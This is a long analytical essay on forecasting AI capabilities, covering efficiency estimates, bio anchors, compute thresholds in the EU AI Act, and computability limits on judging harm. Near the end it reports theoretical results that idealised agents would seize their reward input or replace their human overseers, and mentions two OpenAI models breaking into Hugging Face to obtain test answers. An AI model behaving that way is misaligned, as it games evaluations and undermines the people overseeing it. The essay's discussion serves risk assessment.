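Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, nearly seven times as many, so the cluster could not have trained GPT-4 with the methods of the time. It could train an equally capable model once g^t reaches about 6.8, which takes ln 6.8 ÷ ln g years. For three published rates of efficiency growth, that is about 1.7 years at 3x a year, just over a year at 6x, and under six months at 60x.

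### How fast do algorithms improve?

The 3x rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicts text from standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. Prediction errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow, and the study estimated how much further they fell each year for models and datasets of the same size. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The study covers only pre-training, not post-training enhancements.

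Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6x by a different method. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their model, a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

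In this model, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using k from each generation separately gives factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Each generation had four models, so the k used for the central estimate comes from only twelve models, all from one company.

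The highest rate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the post estimates how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach each level of capability has fallen. An average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60x a year, and the median is 16x. The author expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

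| Estimate | Central rate | Time for the cluster to match GPT-4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.7 years | 1.1 to 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1.1 years | 6 months to never |
| MIRI | 60x | 6 months | 4 months to 2.8 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The first excludes post-training, while MIRI's includes it and concerns only "catch-up", the compute needed to repeat what an earlier model could do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures between 3x and 4x a year: the 2024 pre-training study's estimate, a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and an estimate from the falling prices of open models. I would not read much into their agreement, since they rest on such different kinds of evidence.

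Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate of efficiency gains by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better data. If so, an outsider who has read every published algorithm may still lack much of the efficiency, because developers often keep their best datasets private.

All these rates also come from years when people did the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a median gain of about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates research inside an AI company. This estimate is speculation about an unprecedented situation, but at that rate the cluster would catch up with GPT-4 in under two months.

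### Checking the sum against released models

DeepSeek-V3 is close to a direct test of the calculation. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly what the cluster could do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, it scores 133 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. At a rate of 3x a year, it would have taken about 20 months to match GPT-4, so on this evidence 3x was slightly too slow, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

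A newer pair of models suggests a much higher rate. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has 148 points and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150 points and took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25. If the two were equally capable, the improvement would be more than 100x a year. This overstates the rate because Kimi K2.5 is two points behind, and the rate is also uncertain because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Later developers may also train on the answers of the model they are trying to match, which saves computation without a better algorithm.

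The calculation can therefore give a rough date at which a known capability becomes cheap, but it can't show whether a new kind of system will work. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Past efficiency gains didn't indicate that this technique would succeed. Of the three forecasts, the calculation helps with timing, once somebody has settled feasibility.

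Most people who assemble a dangerous system will download a model rather than train one, so a forecaster needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, put the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

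Even eight months is shorter than the 1.7 years in the slowest central estimate above. A would-be builder can take whichever route is quicker, so the training calculation gives a latest date, and a release of open weights may bring it forward. But the lag depends on a few companies continuing to release open weights. If they stopped, outsiders would have to rely on the training calculation.

The lag is also a poor guide to what a downloaded model can do inside a larger system. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A forecaster could not have worked out that price from a capability score, because the price also depended on the public fixes and the delay in shipping them.

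### Hardware overhang

In the cluster example, the builder knows what to do but lacks computation. The reverse can also happen. In a hardware overhang, enough chips for a powerful system already exist and only an idea is missing. Whoever finds the idea does not have to wait for more chips, so the system could arrive with little warning.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 3 × 10^26 operations to train with today's algorithms. Only the largest developers could train it. Epoch estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26. A discovery that made training 100 times more efficient would bring the requirement down to 3 × 10^24, within reach of the 90-day cluster, but an outsider counting chips would see no change.

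One argument for expecting an overhang is that large gains in algorithmic efficiency have come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the remainder came from a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training data.

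In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, is confident that an expert builder could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do step by step, and some tasks take far fewer operations when done step by step. He also argues that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation, but this is a weaker point because energy per operation does not determine how many operations thinking requires.

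The main argument against an overhang is that finding new ideas also takes chips. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would never have happened if computation had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error and came up with neater explanations afterwards. If that is right, researchers with a large stock of chips soon find ideas that make use of it, because they are already using the chips to search.

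*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the training run. One earlier estimate put a decade of algorithmic progress at 22,000x, but for a very small run of 10^16 operations it might be only 20x. A small laboratory might therefore test a valuable idea and see almost no improvement, while the companies with the most chips would benefit first. Chips are also rarely idle, so when on-demand capacity is sold out, as it was in early 2026, a newcomer has to outbid another buyer.

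These objections apply mainly to ideas that require training a new model, and much less to better ways of using an existing one. For example, the two settings that OpenAI changed for the ARC-AGI-3 games needed no new training. An overhang is therefore most plausible in combinations of existing components, and counting chips would not reveal it.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would be developed, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how to build such a system. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one using the ideas available in 2020, and then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much computation.

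Since no such system existed, Cotra based her estimates of the requirement on biology. Several of these "biological anchors" start from the computation in a human brain and assume different lengths for the tasks that the AI must learn to plan. The largest anchor is the computation that went into evolving human intelligence, about 10^41 operations. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her median requirement was roughly 10^35 operations. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that combining this with her forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

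*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that most of Cotra's inputs held up well, including the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices. The large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%. With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x.

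In a simplified calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the date by ten years. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, so reaching 10^35 requires a 10^12-fold increase. That takes 22 years at 3.6x a year, until 2042, and under 12 years at 10.7x a year, until 2032. The retrospective cites a fuller recalculation, using a later version of Cotra's model, that gives 2030.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined test more easily than they can improve a general ability. Astral Codex Ten argues that image recognition would instead understate general progress, because researchers have already found most of the improvements on an easy task. Cotra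 said she spent less time on this input than on any other.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He compared it with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and predicted strong AI for around 2010. Moravec was nearly right about when supercomputers would reach that power, but strong AI did not arrive then. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on the available hardware, the state of knowledge, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires. He held that only the available hardware follows a smooth curve, and that the forecast fails unless the forecaster also knows the other two.

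Cotra's model included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky argued that a yearly efficiency factor was not enough because researchers switch to different procedures as well as running existing ones with less computation. If efficiency doubled every two or three years and nothing else changed, he wrote, somebody should be able to play professional-level Go with the techniques of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's program AlphaGo used. He thought that absurd. He argued that the builders of AGI would use a method that the forecaster does not know.

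By late 2026, neither side looks entirely right. According to Astral Codex Ten, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has occurred, and progress has mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra relied on. But Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive before 2050 now looks more accurate than Cotra's median estimate. He was also right that cheaper training methods would come, but he misjudged mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time. In his essay, he named it as a technique that might make training cheaper but said he did not expect it to go anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model.

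Yudkowsky thought that an outsider who didn't know AGI's design could still safely say it would come eventually, because brains show that general intelligence is possible and people keep working on the problem. He was sceptical about predicting the timing, and noted that people had foreseen nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903.

### A trillion times more compute

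Cotra had asked how much computation a certain kind of AI would need. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), instead asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 if computers were a trillion times faster. That would allow training runs of 10^35 operations, Cotra's median estimate of what was needed. Kokotajlo described himself as a philosopher and not an AI scientist, and said he expected to overestimate some possibilities and underestimate others.

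He sketched five systems:

- a game-playing agent with a network the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of games and on the internet's text;
- a very large language model that calls tools and copies of itself;
- a simulated world in which intelligent creatures evolve;
- software that designs machines by testing huge numbers of variations in simulation;
- a simulated brain that a search process adjusts until it behaves intelligently.

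Kokotajlo thought it 90% likely that at least one such project would produce transformative AI, while Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. He estimated that raising her 50% to 80% would make her median date about ten years earlier.

The language-model system Kokotajlo imagined fits the description of a modern agent and its scaffold fairly well. It would have a library of functions that split a task into parts, search the web, check facts and combine the results. The model would learn to choose among these functions and to write new ones. It would run in a continuous loop, taking in information, making plans and saving notes for later use, with its goals kept in a text file it could consult. Kokotajlo was an outsider who did not claim to know what builders know, and worked out this general form from parts that were already public.

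Kokotajlo's sketch was much less informative about performance. It described fifty thousand competing copies making a hundred million calls each, but didn't link those numbers to what the system could do. It also didn't show how little computation would be enough for a useful agent. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is about 200 million times smaller than 10^35. This doesn't make Kokotajlo wrong, because he was asking what would suffice. His 90% remains untested because nobody can run the experiment.

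### Ten probabilities multiplied together

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), splits the forecast into ten events that must all happen. They set a high bar for transformative AGI, defining it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have occurred.

| Event by 2043 | Probability |
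|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
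| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The method does impose some discipline, because a forecaster who estimates even a 10% chance of completing all ten steps has to believe that the steps average about 79% each.

The usual objection is that multiplying the steps' probabilities undercounts alternative routes. If ten steps each have a 60% chance, the chance of completing them all is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. If there are two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 60% chance, then each step has an 84% chance and the whole sequence about 17%, nearly 30 times as high. A forecaster who lists only known routes will miss some, which is a form of Yudkowsky's complaint about unknown routes. It is also hard to estimate the chance of a late step on the assumption that all the earlier ones succeeded.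 If the algorithms existed, learned fast and cost little to run, investors would have far stronger reasons to pay for chips and robots than they had in 2023.

Nobody can score the forecast before 2043. As of late 2026, the 16% for running costs looks the most open to doubt. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less, and the efficiency estimates above also suggest that costs are falling. But those trends describe the price of existing abilities, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking about abilities that nobody had yet built.

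To estimate the chance that one specific attack succeeds, such as the Zhuhai hacker's attempt on n8n, a forecaster can multiply the probabilities of its steps, because every condition has to hold. To estimate the chance that anyone will find any way to do serious damage with existing components, the forecaster has to add up these products for many attacks, including ones that nobody has listed.

### Compute thresholds in law

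Some lawmakers regulate models by the number of operations used in training, because they cannot wait for every possible combination to be examined. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

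The threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate the operations before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model will be able to do. It also picks out the companies with the money to comply. As a measure of capability, though, it has dated quickly, as these figures from Epoch AI show:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
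| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The two stronger models took fewer than 10^25 operations and the two weaker ones took more, as the efficiency estimates would suggest. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 three years later. At 6x a year, it takes about 5 × 10^22.

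Enhancements such as tool use make the compute threshold even less reliable, because they can greatly improve a model while adding very little to the compute counted. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A much smaller modification could still change what the model can do.

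Computation used to run a model does not count towards the threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that adding a checker improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as a 26-fold increase in training computation would. With that gain, a model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations would perform on the benchmark like one trained with 10^25, but it would use extra computation on each question. The Act also applies the presumption to each model separately, so two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each stay under the threshold even when somebody combines them into a single system.

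## Must an assessor know how to build a system to judge it possible?

Arithmetic on chips and prices can't show whether a new combination of capabilities will work. Outsiders have sometimes shown that a machine was possible decades before anyone built it, so the common view that only someone who could build a system can judge it is half right. Showing that nobody can build a machine is much harder, and expert builders have got that wrong too.

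### The argument from peak knowledge

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues against putting off AI safety work until AGI is closer, because the people waiting would not notice when it was. In Yudkowsky's view, the first working system appears as soon as the best-informed group in the world can build it, whatever everyone else knows. An ordinary researcher's own sense of difficulty is therefore a poor guide, since other people may have ideas she has never heard of. Even leading researchers can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew, and Yudkowsky tells a similar story about Enrico Fermi and the nuclear chain reaction.

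His next premise is that to know AGI is decades away, a forecaster would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find. Anyone who understood the finished machine that well would be close to building it, so people tend to gain this knowledge only when AGI is near.

Yudkowsky adds that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to researchers whether an invention is fifty years away or two. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a researcher has a 95% chance of seeing no route to AGI when it is fifty years away, and a 90% chance when it is two years away. Her failure to see a route then multiplies the odds of fifty years over two by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which should hardly change anyone's estimate.

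Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, illustrated the point in the comments with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls, and should still expect to need 20 more just before the roll that produces the 1. Another commenter objected that people can learn more about AI by studying it, which they can't do with a die. That is fair, but even with a die we can calculate that the chance of a 1 within the next 14 rolls is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. A forecaster who knows the rate at which something happens may be able to give a sound probability that it will happen within some period, even if she can't say when.

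Yudkowsky also distrusted builders' sense of difficulty. He estimated that one computer-science graduate could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Leading researchers never feel the work getting easier, because their employers pay them to work on whatever is still hard. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%, so the prediction looked much less safe, though it had not failed.

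Passing Yudkowsky's test requires more than knowing how to build a system. The panellists were experts in the field, but they would also have needed the leading project's unpublished results, which are internal to the company. An engineer who builds agents every day at a rival company also lacks those results, and so is in nearly the same position as an outsider.

Yudkowsky also limits the argument to confident claims about timing more than a year or two ahead. It applies equally to predictions that AGI will come soon and predictions that it won't come for decades. He did not doubt that AGI was possible, and he allows that people can sometimes say useful conditional things about the consequences of an invention, whenever it comes.

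The premise about missing pieces is much weaker for a combination of existing components, because by definition no discovery is missing. Anyone can list the parts of the Zhuhai hacker's system. But the premise about peak knowledge still applies. OpenAI's engineers nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, and an outsider with the same model and games might not have thought to change them.

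### What a failed search is worth

Sarah Constantin, who thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did, replied in the comments on the essay. She accepted that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of published research, but pointed out that this is always possible, so the possibility alone can't justify believing that one is. Not seeing a route is still evidence, though weak, that none exists. As a rough check, she noted that new papers at the main conferences surprised her by achieving more than she expected about as often as by achieving less. She would not have expected that pattern if secret research were far ahead, unless the people keeping the secrets were unusually strategic.

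Constantin was confident that nobody would reach strong AI within five to ten years using only concepts published by 2017. The ten years end in 2027, so it is too early to say whether she was right. Her claim was bolder than it may have seemed, because it covered the Transformer, which had been introduced that June in a paper whose implications few readers can have foreseen.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed search should count. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a workable dangerous design exists, and let d be the chance that the assessor would find it if it did. If the assessor finds nothing, the probability falls to:

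p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

With p at 50%, this gives:

| Chance of finding a design that exists | Probability that one exists, after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Knowing how to build a system matters because it raises d, the chance that an assessor will find a dangerous design if one exists. A skilled team that finds no such design after months of searching has learned a good deal about whether one exists, while a newcomer who finds none after thinking about agents for an afternoon has learned almost nothing. The newcomer is also likely to overestimate d, since people who don't know a field can't easily tell how much of it they have left unsearched. Adding assessors helps only if they search in different places, and people who have read the same papers tend to miss the same things. If ten assessors each had an independent 10% chance of finding an existing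 design, they would all miss it 35% of the time, and their failure would lower the probability that one exists from 50% to 26%.

If the search succeeds and the design works, the probability rises to 100%, however small d was. An assessor who would treat success as proof must therefore treat failure as at least some evidence that the system isn't possible. A contributor to the discussion of *Seek Fair Expectations of Others’ Models*, a 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, applied this rule to AGI, saying that anyone who moves a forecast nearer after an impressive result must move it further away when expected results fail to appear. The rule holds because the possible probabilities after the search, weighted by their chances, must average to the probability before it. With d at 10%, the search has a 5% chance of raising the probability from 50% to 100% and a 95% chance of lowering it to 47.4%.

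Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how the evidence would develop. She expected it to keep changing until AGI arrives, so that people can choose when it is strong enough to act on. One of her examples is the ozone layer, where countries acted without a single unmistakable sign. A few people grew worried and investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for their hypothesis, which seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals responsible.

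Grace recommended choosing measurable benchmarks that leave little to personal judgement, and agreeing in advance on how to respond when AI reaches them. This suits an assessor without builder's knowledge, who can read a result without knowing how to produce it. For agents like the one in the Zhuhai case, the benchmark might be breaking into a machine that the agent chose itself, after a single instruction. The session in May would have fallen just short of this. Yudkowsky expected people to argue about any sign short of AGI itself, and the ARC-AGI-3 results give him some support, since GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. A benchmark should therefore specify the harness, or at least state that the score with the best harness counts.

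### Exploratory engineering

The argument that an assessor need not know how to build a system rests on people who showed that a machine was possible before anyone could make it. Eric Drexler called this exploratory engineering, which means working out from known principles what future technology could do, regardless of today's tools. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued in 1959 that the laws of physics allow the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica to be written on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

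Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes two cases from spaceflight. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before one reached space. His equation relates the speed a rocket gains to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that it burns:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

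A rocket must reach about 11.2 km/s to escape Earth's gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, the rocket must weigh e^(11.2/4.4), or about 13, times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is only about 1 km/s, which raises the ratio to about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore recommend liquid fuel and reject gunpowder without knowing how to build a pump or a guidance system. Rejecting every solid fuel would have been a mistake, because chemists later made some with much faster exhausts, and engineers have used them to put satellites into orbit.

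Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites about 19 years before they came into use. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on the size of its orbit. At about 36,000 km above the equator, it takes one day, so the satellite stays over the same spot. Three such satellites can relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. Clarke could work this out from Newton's laws and some geometry, and leave building the satellites to others.

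Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to make its point, and that the method's record might look far worse if we could see all the failed attempts. The two successes show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Neither calculation supplied a date, because the delays of 41 and 19 years depended on money, politics and engineering, which the equations left out.

Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, state what the AI systems can do and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time or resources they would need to develop it. For a system much cleverer than its assessor, it suggests starting with a weaker system that is easier to understand. If a billion AI workers as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too, so the assessor can treat the estimate for the weaker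 system as a minimum for what the stronger one could do. The same reasoning can apply to a combination of existing capabilities. If a competent person could carry out an attack with public tools, an agent that matches that person at every step probably could too, and the assessor need not know how the agent works inside.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard applied exploratory engineering to the behaviour of AI. Testing can examine only systems that exist, so they looked at properties that follow from an agent's mathematical form. They used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. It assigns a weight to every universe a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones, revises the weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI itself, but the results they discuss also hold for versions a computer could in principle run.

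Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several agents of this kind would take control of their input to give themselves reward, like laboratory rats that kept pressing a lever wired to their brains instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depended on people for its rewards would try to replace those people with something more reliable. Hibbard then found conditions that avoid the first problem. One is that the designers define the agent's goal in terms of the agent's own model of the world.

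These are conditional statements about consequences, the kind Yudkowsky allowed. They help an assessor only if a real system is enough like the model. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts doubt that approximations of AIXI will lead to human-level AI; the approximation they cite could play Pac-Man and other simple games. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test behaved a little like an agent seizing its source of reward. But nobody could have derived from AIXI that those models would try this or could do it.

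### Does AI have laws as firm as those of rocketry?

Tsiolkovsky had a nearly exact law and inputs he could measure, and the law's output answered his question, because a rocket that reaches 11.2 km/s can escape Earth. No known law of AI meets all three conditions.

Prediction error falls predictably as models and datasets grow. But an assessor wants to know whether a system can break into a network, and no formula converts prediction error into that ability. The calculation also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and one published range for the yearly improvement runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. Tsiolkovsky could not have chosen between hydrogen and gunpowder as rocket fuels if he had known their exhaust speeds only to within a factor of 50.

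The formula p^N gives the chance of completing a task of N steps when each step succeeds with probability p. It resembles a law for predicting a system's performance from its parts, but it assumes that the steps are independent, and it underestimated GPT-5.5's success on a long chain of tasks by a factor of two. In 2021, without such a law, Kokotajlo could foresee the general form of today's agents but not how well they would work.

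Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, names two things that no machine can do, however intelligent: break the laws of physics, or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. These limits don't rule out anything a human can do, and humans can already do serious damage. Fox also recalls that prominent computer scientists wrongly predicted that no machine would ever invent logical proofs or beat a top-ranked professional at Go.

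Unlike Tsiolkovsky, an assessor of combinations can work with parts that already exist. She can measure each part, and often join a few to see what happens. Measurements on the real parts can then replace the missing law, if someone has the skill and permission to connect them.

### One design or all designs

An assessor needs only one workable design to show that a set of components could be dangerous, but to show that it could not be, they must rule out every design or find a limit that no design can avoid.

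An assessor cannot feasibly rule out designs one at a time because there are too many. Thirty components allow 2^30, or about a billion, possible selections, without counting the ways to connect them or the instructions someone might write. New releases will increase the number of components each month.

An assessor can sometimes use a known limit to rule out a system without knowing how to build it. For example, an attacker who has to guess a random 128-bit key faces about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all. A better scaffold doesn't change that, and an assessor can know it without knowing anything about AI. But the limit applies only to systems that guess the key, and an agent might instead trick an employee into revealing it. The assessor therefore has to show that every way of causing the harm requires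 guessing the key. This takes harm-domain knowledge, such as where the company stores its keys, who can read them, and what else protects the data.

| Claim | What would establish it | What the assessor must know |
|---|---|---|
| These components could be dangerous together | One design that works | How to check that design, and enough about the target to see that harm would follow |
| This particular design will not work | One necessary step that fails | Why that step fails and why the design needs it |
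| No design can do this harm, because of a limit | A limit that every design must meet | The limit, and all the routes to the harm |
| No design can do this harm, although no single limit prevents it | The failure of every possible design | Everything that anyone could try, which nobody knows |

It still takes work to show that a system is possible. A design on paper can fail in a detail its author never considered. The n8n attack, for example, failed because none of the targets had an open web form. An assessor's small doubts about each step also compound, as errors do on long tasks. Experience building systems helps because a builder has seen which steps tend to break. But the assessor doesn't have to invent the design. Checking someone else's is usually easier, and reading the record of a demonstration is easier still. A reader who had never built an agent could follow Unit 42's account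 of the Zhuhai session and see how far the session got.

Limits can also go out of date. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computation, so a claim that a system is impossible because of limited resources should state the amount of resources it assumes and the date it was made.

In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, partly because doing so would have required a claim about every novice and every way of using the model. The public can learn little from this about how likely the harm is, and a critic could fairly object that almost any powerful tool would fail the same test. An assessor can answer this objection by estimating the probability that an attacker with a stated budget and level of skill would succeed, and by reporting how hard anyone has looked for a way to do it.

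### What computability theory rules out

One argument seems to show that nobody, builder or outsider, can judge whether a program is dangerous. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which reached a journal in 2021, start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take every possible program and input and correctly determine whether the program will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

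1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could examine any program and input and always determine correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then performs a harmful act.
3. The new program does harm if T stops. If T never stops, the new program never reaches the harmful act.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I.
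5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem is more general. It covers any property that depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from this that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived.

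The proof about harm applies to a procedure that must handle every program. A forecaster doesn't need such a procedure to judge one system, or a few thousand. Anybody can see, for example, that a program which prints one word and stops will hurt no one.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the fifth Busy Beaver value, which researchers have since determined. This value is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, before it stops. Finding it requires deciding whether each such machine ever stops, and no procedure can do that for machines of every size. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the answer as 47,176,870, with a computer-checked proof that covers all 181,385,789 machines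 that had to be considered.

The team relied on deciders, programs that return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes other deciders that the final proof did not use. Each decider is designed to recognise one kind of endless behaviour, and the team ran the machines through one after another. No decider could settle the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. A safety assessor can work in much the same way, applying several partial methods that may each return "unknown", then studying the unresolved cases more closely.

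Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state one. Most of the people who later helped prove it had no academic affiliation, and worked in software or were students.

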